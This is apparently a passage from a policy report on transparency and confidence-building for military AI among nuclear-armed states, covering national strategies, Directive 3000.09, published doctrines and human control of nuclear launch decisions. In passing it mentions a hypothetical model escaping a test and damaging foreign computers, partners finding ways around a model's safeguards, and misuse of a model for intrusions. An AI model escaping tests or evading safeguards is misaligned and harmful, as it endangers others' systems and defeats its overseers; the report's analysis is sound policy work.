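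The State Council does not mention the armed forces. The closest it comes is a clause about applying AI to "maintaining and shaping national security", and it does not explain what shaping involves. Translation adds to the doubt, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety from accidents and security from deliberate harm. The translator of the English version that Georgetown University published had to choose between the two each time, so where an American reads "safety", the original may mean defence against foreign attack.

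The Opinions also aim to speed up "new quality productive forces", the official term for industry driven by advanced technology. Seven months later, China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for the "efficient fusion" of those forces with "new quality combat capability", according to Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026). The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan prioritises the army's transition to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. An analyst who reads the two documents together will suspect that the civilian programme is also meant to supply the military one.

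Parts of the Five-Year Plan are also reassuring. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds much more on safety than in the previous plan, including risk management over the whole life of an AI system. But the planners name only data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as risks. They mention artificial general intelligence, AI with broad human-like ability, only to say that China should explore pathways to it. That wording should reassure Americans who believe Beijing is staking everything on getting there first.

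Of the two main documents, the American one is more alarming but also more useful to a rival, because it shows that the US military intends to automate quickly and describes what the government thinks might go wrong. The "AI+" Opinions contain almost nothing about the Chinese armed forces.

Official publications can also create confusion. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order in September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that federal agencies are to use the new term in their official communications. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, so a foreign analyst who finds the term in an American military document might think the United States has fielded such a system, when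 the document refers to an ordinary chatbot. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that a few days after signing the order, Trump put the head of US intelligence in charge of a new task force on the technology. Rivals are likely to assume that its work is secret and directed at them, regardless of what the group does.

### Whether a promise to lead feeds rivalry

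Critics of such strategies can object that a government that announces its intention to dominate AI gives its rivals a reason to race. The SIPRI survey lends this some support. Boulanin and colleagues found that Chinese and Russian documents and commentaries often referred to American plans, and that both countries were prioritizing the same military uses of AI. Both were evidently reading what Washington published, and it did not persuade them to slow down. China has also announced ambitious goals of its own. USSC's *Intelligent everything*, from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, traces the "AI+" policy back to a 2017 plan to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the new Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to reach that goal.

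Defenders of publication usually reply that a known ambition is safer than a guessed one. Had China published nothing, American planners would have seen its chip factories and data centres and assumed a military purpose. Published goals narrow the range of guesses, and outsiders can check them against results. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) did this for the American plan. It found that by late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54, and was still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources. This record is much less frightening than the phrase "global dominance" suggests, although a pessimistic planner would wonder what was being done on the 33 unverified recommendations.

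The reply is convincing about targets, budgets and timetables, which a rival can check, but not about slogans. SIPRI had already found in 2020 that nuclear-armed states were determined to lead the world in AI, so another declaration of that aim adds no information and may still cause offence. A government could publish the details without the talk of a race. Few do, probably because they write strategies mainly for their own officials, companies and voters. A good foreign analyst will allow for that, but the analyst's political superiors may notice only the slogans.

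### Testing guidance from governments

Government testing of AI expanded in 2025 and 2026, but most of what governments publish concerns commercial models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is in charge of testing. According to the Wilson Center, CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST has also drafted an analysis of security gaps in AI data centres.

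These evaluations are an unusual kind of transparency because the United States is disclosing what it knows about a rival's products. Beijing can learn how American officials test a model and which abilities worry them, but nothing about American military systems. The Wilson Center adds that the public record does not show how American agencies use the results.

Other governments have published more general guidance. In January 2025 Britain issued a voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks and countermeasures. Chinese regulators also require companies to register algorithms and undergo security assessments, and the Five-Year Plan would strengthen both requirements.

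In June 2026 a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

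A rival can thus learn that the tests exist, but not their results or the threshold. Disclosing the tests still has some value, because it shows that Washington wants to examine dangerous models before they spread. The secrecy is also understandable, since the results could help attackers choose a model. But the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so Chinese officials may reasonably suspect that it will use the tests to pick models for its own operations. An earlier section of the order calls for stronger cyber defence of national security systems, a legal category that includes military command and control. That is better news for Chinese officials, because no nuclear-armed state would gain from a hacker causing a false alarm in the American command and control system.

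Guidance on testing commercial models may not apply to nuclear forces, because nobody can test an early-warning system on real nuclear attacks the way a company can test a chatbot on millions of real questions. Boulanin and colleagues advised states to keep machine learning out of nuclear command and control until reliable testing methods exist. A government could make its guidance more useful to rivals by stating which military uses it lacks adequate tests for. This would be somewhat embarrassing, but it would give other states a reason to expect restraint.

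### What companies add

Government documents leave out much of what a rival wants to know, because governments do not build the leading models. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose development governments led from the start. They also expect commercial models to end up in military tools, since AI companies have partnered with defence contractors.

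Companies disclose most through system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, testing and known risks. A system card is usually a better source than a national strategy for a foreign analyst estimating capability, because it reports measurements of an existing product rather than hopes for future technology.

Public disclosure does not always calm other states. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the alarm this caused in Washington before the June order. Officials in Beijing and Moscow could read the same announcement, and the news that an American company had a powerful hacking tool was probably more memorable than its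 decision to hold the tool back. According to the Wilson Center, the US government then temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's new system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

Foreign analysts also have reasons to doubt what companies publish. A company chooses its own tests and profits if customers think its model is powerful. The Wilson Center reports, citing people involved, that Anthropic's leaders described their system to the White House as an "unstoppable weapon". A system card covers the version on sale, but an army might use one with fewer safeguards. Companies also cannot commit their governments to anything.

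If a company quickly publishes an incident report admitting that its model escaped a test and damaged foreign computers, the victim has some evidence that it was an accident. Reports of misuse are less likely to build confidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The report may have helped those organisations, but a public accusation does not reassure the Chinese government.

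The idea of treating company disclosures as confidence-building measures owes much to a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. Shoker and colleagues, who came from universities, think tanks and companies including Anthropic and Microsoft, published the proceedings in August 2023. They listed seven measures for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

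| Proposal from 2023 | Has it become practice? |
|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Not among companies; governments would have to create them |
| Incident sharing | Partly. Companies publish some reports, and a California law of 2025 requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Yes, for most major releases by the leading American companies |
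| Content provenance and watermarks (marks that identify AI-generated material) | Partly. China has required labels since September 2025, and several Western companies add them voluntarily |
| Collaborative red teaming (joint attempts to make a model misbehave) | Yes, among some companies and friendly governments. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 |
| Table-top exercises | Partly, mostly among researchers and officials |
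| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Partly. Britain's institute gives away its testing software, but the new American benchmarks are classified |

The most successful proposals are those a company can carry out alone or with partners it already trusts. System cards spread quickly because customers and regulators at home wanted them, and foreign governments benefited as a side effect. Hotlines and joint exercises between rivals would do more in a crisis, but no company can arrange them without its government.

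Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. The workshop's list does not include this form of openness. It lets an American agency test a Chinese model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. Chinese analysts cannot do the same with the leading American models, because their owners keep the weights secret. The United States can therefore verify more of what it reads about Chinese commercial AI than China can verify about American commercial AI, even though the American government and American companies publish more documents.

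## Military-use measures: doctrines, contact points and research disclosure

Civilian AI strategies usually do not specify how the armed forces intend to use AI. The second category of measures addresses that gap through published doctrine, contact points and research disclosure.

Boulanin and colleagues chose US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets the department's rules on autonomy in weapons, as a model for published policy. They valued its guidance on use and its design and purchasing safeguards against loss of control, system failure and cyberattack. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and few governments have published anything as detailed, so it is a good test of how much a rival can learn from a published policy.

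### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The January 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a particular ship is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

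Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research at the first review and the one for acquisition at the second. They have to verify, among other things, that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
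- the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator;
- testing takes account of what an enemy might do to confuse it;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms, or commanders want to use the weapon against very different targets, it needs fresh approval.

The senior review does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, to supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles or deployed drones by engaging equipment rather than people, or to systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The exemption for supervised defences covers the same type of weapon as the American Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down a British and an American aircraft in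 Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen.

For a nuclear-armed rival, though, the exemptions matter less than what the directive does not cover at all, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. The directive therefore requires no review of an unarmed drone that follows missile submarines, software for breaking into a command network, or a program that recommends targets to a commander. These are among the uses of AI most likely to make a state doubt its second-strike capability.

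### The 2023 revision and the 2026 order to rewrite

The 2023 revision made the directive longer and clearer, but not much stricter. According to Breaking Defense, it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart showing which weapons need review, and a working group to advise the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the Pentagon's own news story, also described the directive's core as unchanged.

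The 2012 definition, as FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) quoted it at the time, referred to intervention by a "human operator", and the 2023 definition has only "operator". The deletion did not change the meaning, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person, but it could alarm a foreign reader who compared the two versions. A more substantial edit extended the exemption for supervised defences, which already covered crewed platforms and installations in 2012, to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. This extension matters more as navies send drones into contested waters.

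The directive is under revision again. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the memorandum also requires a yearly review, the first fixed cycle in the directive's history. The deadline for the update passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

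A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision of its autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was worried about unintended harm to Americans and their allies. A rival would also worry about unintended harm to its own forces.

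Another congressional committee, the Senate Armed Services Committee, completed a draft defence act in June that would codify the review process and create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A law would be harder to reverse than a directive, since a president can quickly discard a predecessor's policy. NSPM-11, for example, rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* notes.

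### Why "appropriate levels of human judgment" is weaker than it sounds

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although many readers take the phrase to mean that. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, which rules out such approval. A commander can satisfy the rule by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. That decision may come hours before the weapon fires, and the commander may not know what it will fire at.

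The Pentagon has also never defined "appropriate". American diplomats told UN talks in 2018 that the term was deliberately flexible, since the right level of judgment varies between weapons and situations. This flexibility makes sense because a gun that defends a ship against missiles has seconds to react, and a sailor who had to approve every shot would probably lose the ship. A single fixed standard would either ban such guns or be too weak to restrain other weapons. But the flexibility also means a foreign government cannot name an American weapon that would clearly break the rule.

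The directive's wording leaves a further gap, because its central rule requires weapons to be designed to *allow* people to exercise judgment but does not require people to exercise it. Separate provisions cover training and using weapons with care. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel actually exercise judgment. It would also spell out what this involves, such as means for operators to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control, and records of how it selected its targets. A rival would learn considerably more from these requirements, but the text is still a committee draft, and the Pentagon's request for this year would cut the budget of the office in charge of checking the weapons by two-thirds.

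Other governments use similar phrases with different meanings. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, a 2024 British directive uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while wider British policy uses "meaningful human control". *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) observes that some states may take human control to mean that a person approves each action, and others that a person supervises and can step in. Two governments could therefore agree to the same wording on human control and field quite different weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds that even in the American debate, people routinely confuse the categories of autonomous weapon.

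Press coverage makes the confusion worse. In June 2026 the Russian news site Life.ru summarised a Bloomberg story about updated American targeting doctrine, which would give AI a larger role in choosing targets. The headline, *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), means "The Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets for strikes in future wars". A Russian official who read only the headline would get a much more frightening picture than one who read the summary.

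### What a foreign planner can infer

Suppose a Chinese planner learns that the United States will station armed autonomous boats near a Chinese submarine base. The planner can infer from the directive that senior officials probably reviewed the boats twice, that the designers set limits on time and area, and that the crews have some way to turn the weapons off. The planner cannot assume that a human will choose each target, because the directive permits weapons that choose their own.

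The planner cannot find out whether the boats received a waiver, what their limits are, or how often they may fail. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but gives no number. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms. This rule is sensible because it lets engineers correct faults, but anything the planner learns about the boats' behaviour could soon be out of date.

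DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment when reporters asked about reviews of particular weapons. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, but notices to Congress help a rival only if they become public. Foreign governments therefore know the American review procedure in detail but not the outcome of any review.

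The Pentagon could release some of this information, such as a yearly count of reviews, approvals, refusals and waivers, without identifying any weapon. A count with no refusals would be less reassuring than the directive, which may be one reason the Pentagon does not publish these figures.

### What the nine states have published

The table lists each state's main public text on military AI, excluding nuclear posture documents. For several states, this text is a diplomatic paper or press statement rather than a doctrine.

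| State | Main published text | Date | Stated limit on use | Disclosed research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 | January 2023; rewrite ordered June 2026 | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior review, with exemptions | Public programme pages of the research agency DARPA |
| China | Position paper on regulating military uses of AI | December 2021 | Weapons should stay under human control, and people should be able to halt them | No official list; contracts and journals give clues |
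| Russia | Armed forces' concept for weapons that use AI | 2022; shared at UN talks in 2023 | People keep control and responsibility | Little beyond publicity for a military technology park |
| France | Defence AI strategy; defence ethics committee's opinion | March 2024; January 2025 | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | Selected projects of the defence AI agency, including a robotic combat unit |
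| United Kingdom | JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI | November 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" | General descriptions from the defence laboratory |
| India | Framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces | October 2024 | Criteria for reliability and safety; no clear limit on autonomy | A list of 75 defence AI products, published in 2022 |
| Pakistan | Proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons; no public doctrine | 2023 | Would ban weapons without meaningful human control | An air force AI centre, with few details |
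| Israel | Army statement on data systems in intelligence work; no public doctrine | June 2024 | Analysts must check targets independently | A defence ministry AI administration, with few details |
| North Korea | None known | None | None known | State media reports of AI drone tests |

The American and British texts are the most informative because officials must follow them when they buy and test weapons. India's framework is similar but concerns whether a system is trustworthy, so it reveals more about how India would test an autonomous weapon than about whether it would build one.

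China's position paper advises other countries as much as it describes China's own forces. It warns that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). It urges major countries in particular not to seek absolute military advantage, a request Washington could easily read as aimed at the United States. It does not explain how a Chinese officer should decide whether to use an autonomous weapon. In its 2018 contribution to UN talks, China defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that a machine would qualify only if nobody could stop it once it had started. Under that definition, a state could oppose such weapons and still field almost any autonomous system engineers are likely to build.

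France has taken a clearer position than most by ruling out fully autonomous lethal weapons, though the scope of that position depends on how "fully" is defined. In 2021 the defence ethics committee, a group of civilian and military experts advising the armed forces minister, rejected weapons that could change their own rules of operation or act outside the chain of command. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, subject to conditions. Its January 2025 opinion covers the ethics of defence AI more broadly. These opinions do not bind the armed forces, so a rival should not treat them as doctrine. But they show which arguments French ministers hear before they decide, and few other nuclear-armed states publish anything comparable.

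Pakistan's proposed ban would constrain India at least as much as Pakistan, and a state that expects to be behind in a technology has good reason to want it banned. The proposal may still be sincere, but it is poor evidence of what the Pakistani air force is doing. The Russian concept is closer to a real doctrine, though it is much vaguer about who approves a weapon, and on what grounds, than the American directive is.

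### Contact points

A foreign official with a question about any of these texts first has to find the right person to ask. Boulanin and colleagues proposed contact points because several ministries and departments usually share responsibility for military AI, which makes it hard to know whom to approach. The American directive, for example, divides duties among a dozen offices and groups of offices, from the chief AI officer to the regional commanders.

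The proposed policy contact would gather information from across the government and explain official thinking. This person would handle slower questions than a hotline operator, who has to find out within minutes whether a drone is lost or attacking. Such questions might include whether a new command will have authority over nuclear-capable aircraft, or whether a revised definition changes what the navy may deploy.

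No nuclear-armed state is known to have published such a contact for foreign governments. The nearest American equivalent is in the directive, which instructs officials to send requests for weapon reviews to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. An embassy in Washington could guess that this is the right office to approach, but the address is meant for Pentagon staff. France, India, Israel and Russia have each created a defence body for AI, and Britain has a Defence AI Centre, but creating these bodies does not in itself authorise them to talk to rival states.

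According to Lonergan, the White House announced in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to form "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The channel could help after an accident, but the person who answers may have no authority to discuss doctrine.

Naming a contact would be easy. Governments already list diplomatic and technical contacts for cyberspace in a UN directory that opened in 2024. The harder problem is that the official may know little or be forbidden to share what they know. Military AI contacts could also stop responding when relations worsen. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary. A policy contact is therefore most useful in calm periods, when officials can clear up a misunderstanding before anyone builds a weapon in response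 to it.

### Open research listings

Boulanin and colleagues cite the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, as their example of research disclosure. Its public web pages are unusually open, typically giving each programme's purpose and general approach, and often the technical obstacles. Boulanin and colleagues describe the website as covering all the projects DARPA currently funds, which overstates its coverage because DARPA also funds classified work.

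A public list of DARPA programmes shows rivals which problems the US military wants to solve. It is a poor guide to what the military can do, because DARPA deliberately backs risky ideas, and many of them fail or never reach the armed forces. A foreign analyst who reads the list as a catalogue of coming weapons will therefore overestimate the United States. Analysts who know how DARPA works can still learn which technical obstacles remain. For example, they could infer from DARPA's public programme on protecting machine learning from deception that American researchers did not consider the problem solved.

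Disclosing a system's purpose can also cause alarm. In the 2010s DARPA openly developed Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship designed to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines. The stated target could reassure China and Russia somewhat, since their main missile submarines are nuclear-powered, but only if they believed that nobody would adapt the ship. It could not reassure North Korea, whose first missile submarines were diesel-electric. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the spending watchdog of Congress, used submarine detection to illustrate how hard it is to train military AI, since people must first collect and label many images of submarines. Foreign navies may pay more attention to the American interest in detecting submarines than to the difficulty.

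The larger weakness is that the public record is incomplete. Another GAO review, in 2022, found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities excluded classified ones, and that its AI strategies did not fully describe spending or risks. The projects most relevant to a rival's nuclear forces are also the most likely to be secret. If the public inventory includes no project for tracking mobile missile launchers, the rival cannot conclude that none exists.

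Outsiders can partly make up for this with records that governments did not intend as disclosures. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University used 343 Chinese military contracts to study what kinds of AI the armed forces were buying. Such work depends on access to the contracts, and China has an incentive to hide them, which would leave foreign analysts with less information than before. If China had published a short official list, it could have corrected the researchers' mistakes.

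### Doctrine and practice

A sceptic can object that armed forces write doctrine for the public and then do what works, and some evidence supports this. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO review of 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

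The GAO's finding rests on a small sample of ten projects, some at an early stage, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that does not have the force of Directive 3000.09. The GAO found that officials can endorse a principle without funding the staff to carry it out, and a foreign planner should expect the same elsewhere. It did not find that the Pentagon had fielded an autonomous weapon without the required approval.

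Forces can also comply with a doctrine while using AI in ways that would worry a rival, as recent wars suggest. In February 2024 the United States used machine learning to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. American officials said that people checked the results. The rules on autonomous weapons did not apply because the software only identified targets. CSIS argues that the chain of software from detection to attack should now be treated as a weapon system in its own right, which would close much of this gap.

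Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that lock on to a target after an operator selects it, so they can finish the attack when jamming cuts the radio link. Under the American directive, these would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, provided the operator chose the specific target. To an observer, though, they look much like drones that pick their own targets.

Israel's war in Gaza is the most troubling case. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing some people whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants. The army disputed the report and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, but a person approves the target in both accounts, so either process would satisfy a doctrine that promised only human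 approval. A more useful disclosure would cover how long reviewers have, what evidence they see, and how often they reject the system's recommendations.

Doctrine has some effect. If Directive 3000.09 did not constrain the Pentagon, the White House would have had little reason to order a rewrite within 90 days. Restraint can also come from outside the government. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside such weapons. That could mildly reassure a rival about current American weapons, but the dispute also showed that the Pentagon wants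 to keep the option of using models this way.

American policy is moving towards more autonomy. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force, and Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, although Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Foreign governments know the command's mission and target date, but they do not yet know which version of Directive 3000.09 its weapons will have to satisfy.

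## Nuclear measures: statements that humans decide on nuclear use

The United States has promised to keep people in the process that leads to the use of nuclear weapons. This is stricter than its policy on conventional weapons, since Directive 3000.09 allows a commander to activate a conventional weapon that then chooses its own targets. Boulanin and colleagues included a guarantee that launch decisions are not fully automated among their nuclear measures, and it has become the best known measure on their list.

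France, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and the United States have all endorsed texts on human control of nuclear use, and China has accepted one sentence on it in talks with the United States. Russia, India, Israel and North Korea have no clear official position. Nearly all the existing texts use the words "human control", so readers can easily miss how much they differ in the steps they cover.

### From the sensor to the launch order

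A launch in response to a warning of attack has five steps, and AI could play a part in each. The last column of the table describes stricter human control than any government has promised.

| Step | What AI could do | What human control would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pick out a missile's heat or radar echo from the background | Operators can look at the raw signal and switch off the filter |
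| Analysis | Merge many signals and estimate whether an attack is under way | Officers can check the estimate against evidence that did not pass through the same model |
| Options | Select targets and rank possible responses | Officers can add options that the software left out, including waiting |
| Decision | Choose whether to launch | An authorised person decides, with enough time and information to refuse |
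| Transmission | Authenticate the order and send it to the forces | People confirm the order, and nothing goes out by default |

Much of the confusion about human control comes from two engineering phrases. A process with a person "in the loop" stops until that person acts, while a process with a person "on the loop" continues unless that person intervenes. If a duty officer freezes in panic, a missile launches only under the second arrangement. A promise of human control over nuclear weapons could mean either arrangement, as it could for conventional weapons.

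Human control largely ends once the launch order has gone out, because crews cannot recall a ballistic missile. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo in development, would have to steer itself over very long distances after a human released it. A promise that humans will make the launch decision does not cover how such a weapon behaves after launch.

### What the main statements cover

In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a working paper on responsible practices to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) traces how the working paper's wording spread to later documents. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They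 also promised procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and weigh their options. This second promise does not mention AI, but more time gives leaders more control over the decision.

The Pentagon adopted similar language that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy. The Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" in every case for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. Including ending means that a machine should not be able to keep a nuclear war going after the president has decided to stop.

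As worded, both texts cover the whole process, from the sensors ("informing") to the launch order ("executing"). But both apply only to "critical" actions, and Su and colleagues point out that no state has fully spelled out which actions those are. The Pentagon could reasonably count the final judgement that an attack is under way as critical but leave out the software that cleans up radar data, even though the president would never see whatever that software discarded.

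Britain's own policy, from June 2022, is narrower. It commits Britain to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any AI in the systems around them. Humans must therefore decide on nuclear use, but the policy openly allows for AI at the other steps.

In September 2024 more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Blueprint repeats the 2022 wording on informing and executing decisions. Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers endorsed it, but China, which attended the summit, did not.

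Two months later, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and stressed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American officials had publicly asked China and Russia for such a statement that May. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so China could keep to it and still let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response. Those steps matter most to an American planner who worries that China is moving towards launch on warning.

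American law goes further on the transmission of nuclear orders. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision. A framework issued under Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security had already forbidden agencies to remove humans from the process. President Trump has rescinded that memorandum, so the framework's status is unclear.

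### Washington and Beijing in 2026

A week before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, two members of Congress urged Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of nuclear launch decisions, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). The official Chinese account of the talks, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), contains no such commitment. In it, Xi tells Trump that "AI must be kept under human control", but this is one leader's remark about AI in general, in a passage about preventing misuse and developing the technology for good. The announcements of the new AI dialogue and incident channel, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons either.

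The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent's version is broader than the Lima sentence because it includes conventional war, but weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. He did not name nuclear weapons, although a nuclear launch is presumably a major military action.

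Beijing described the meeting differently. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate to keep AI always under human control, but the article mentions no agreement on military AI. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

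Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons after Lima, but only the United States described an agreement after Shenzhen, and it did so through Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose job is economic policy. An Indian or Russian analyst should therefore still treat the Lima sentence as the Chinese position and Bessent's remarks as an American summary of a conversation. The presidents did agree to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". That phrase is much looser than the nuclear term, since Chinese officials also use it for trade and Taiwan, but the plan would be an obvious place to restate and extend the Lima sentence.

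### Russia, South Asia, Israel and North Korea

The closest Russia has come to such a statement is a December 2024 interview with Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, in the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*. Karakaev called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because engineers had not yet fully studied even the AI that his forces were introducing for routine tasks. He added that the weapons required constant human attention because of their "colossal power".

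The word "currently" weakens the assurance, since better technology could remove the main reason Karakaev gave. He also commands only the land-based missiles and does not set national policy. Still, Su and colleagues cite Western studies that found broad agreement among Russian experts on keeping humans at the centre of nuclear decisions. But at UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has rejected any discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement" as inappropriate. A nuclear promise that covered more than the final decision would have to specify those forms and degrees.

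India has no official position on AI in nuclear decisions, but it published its command structure in 2003. Only a political council can authorise nuclear use, with advice from an executive council. Other governments therefore know who is supposed to decide, but not what software the advisers rely on. Retired Indian officers and other analysts have called for a declaration against autonomous launch. Since India already reserves the decision for its political leaders, a declaration covering only that decision would require it to give up very little.

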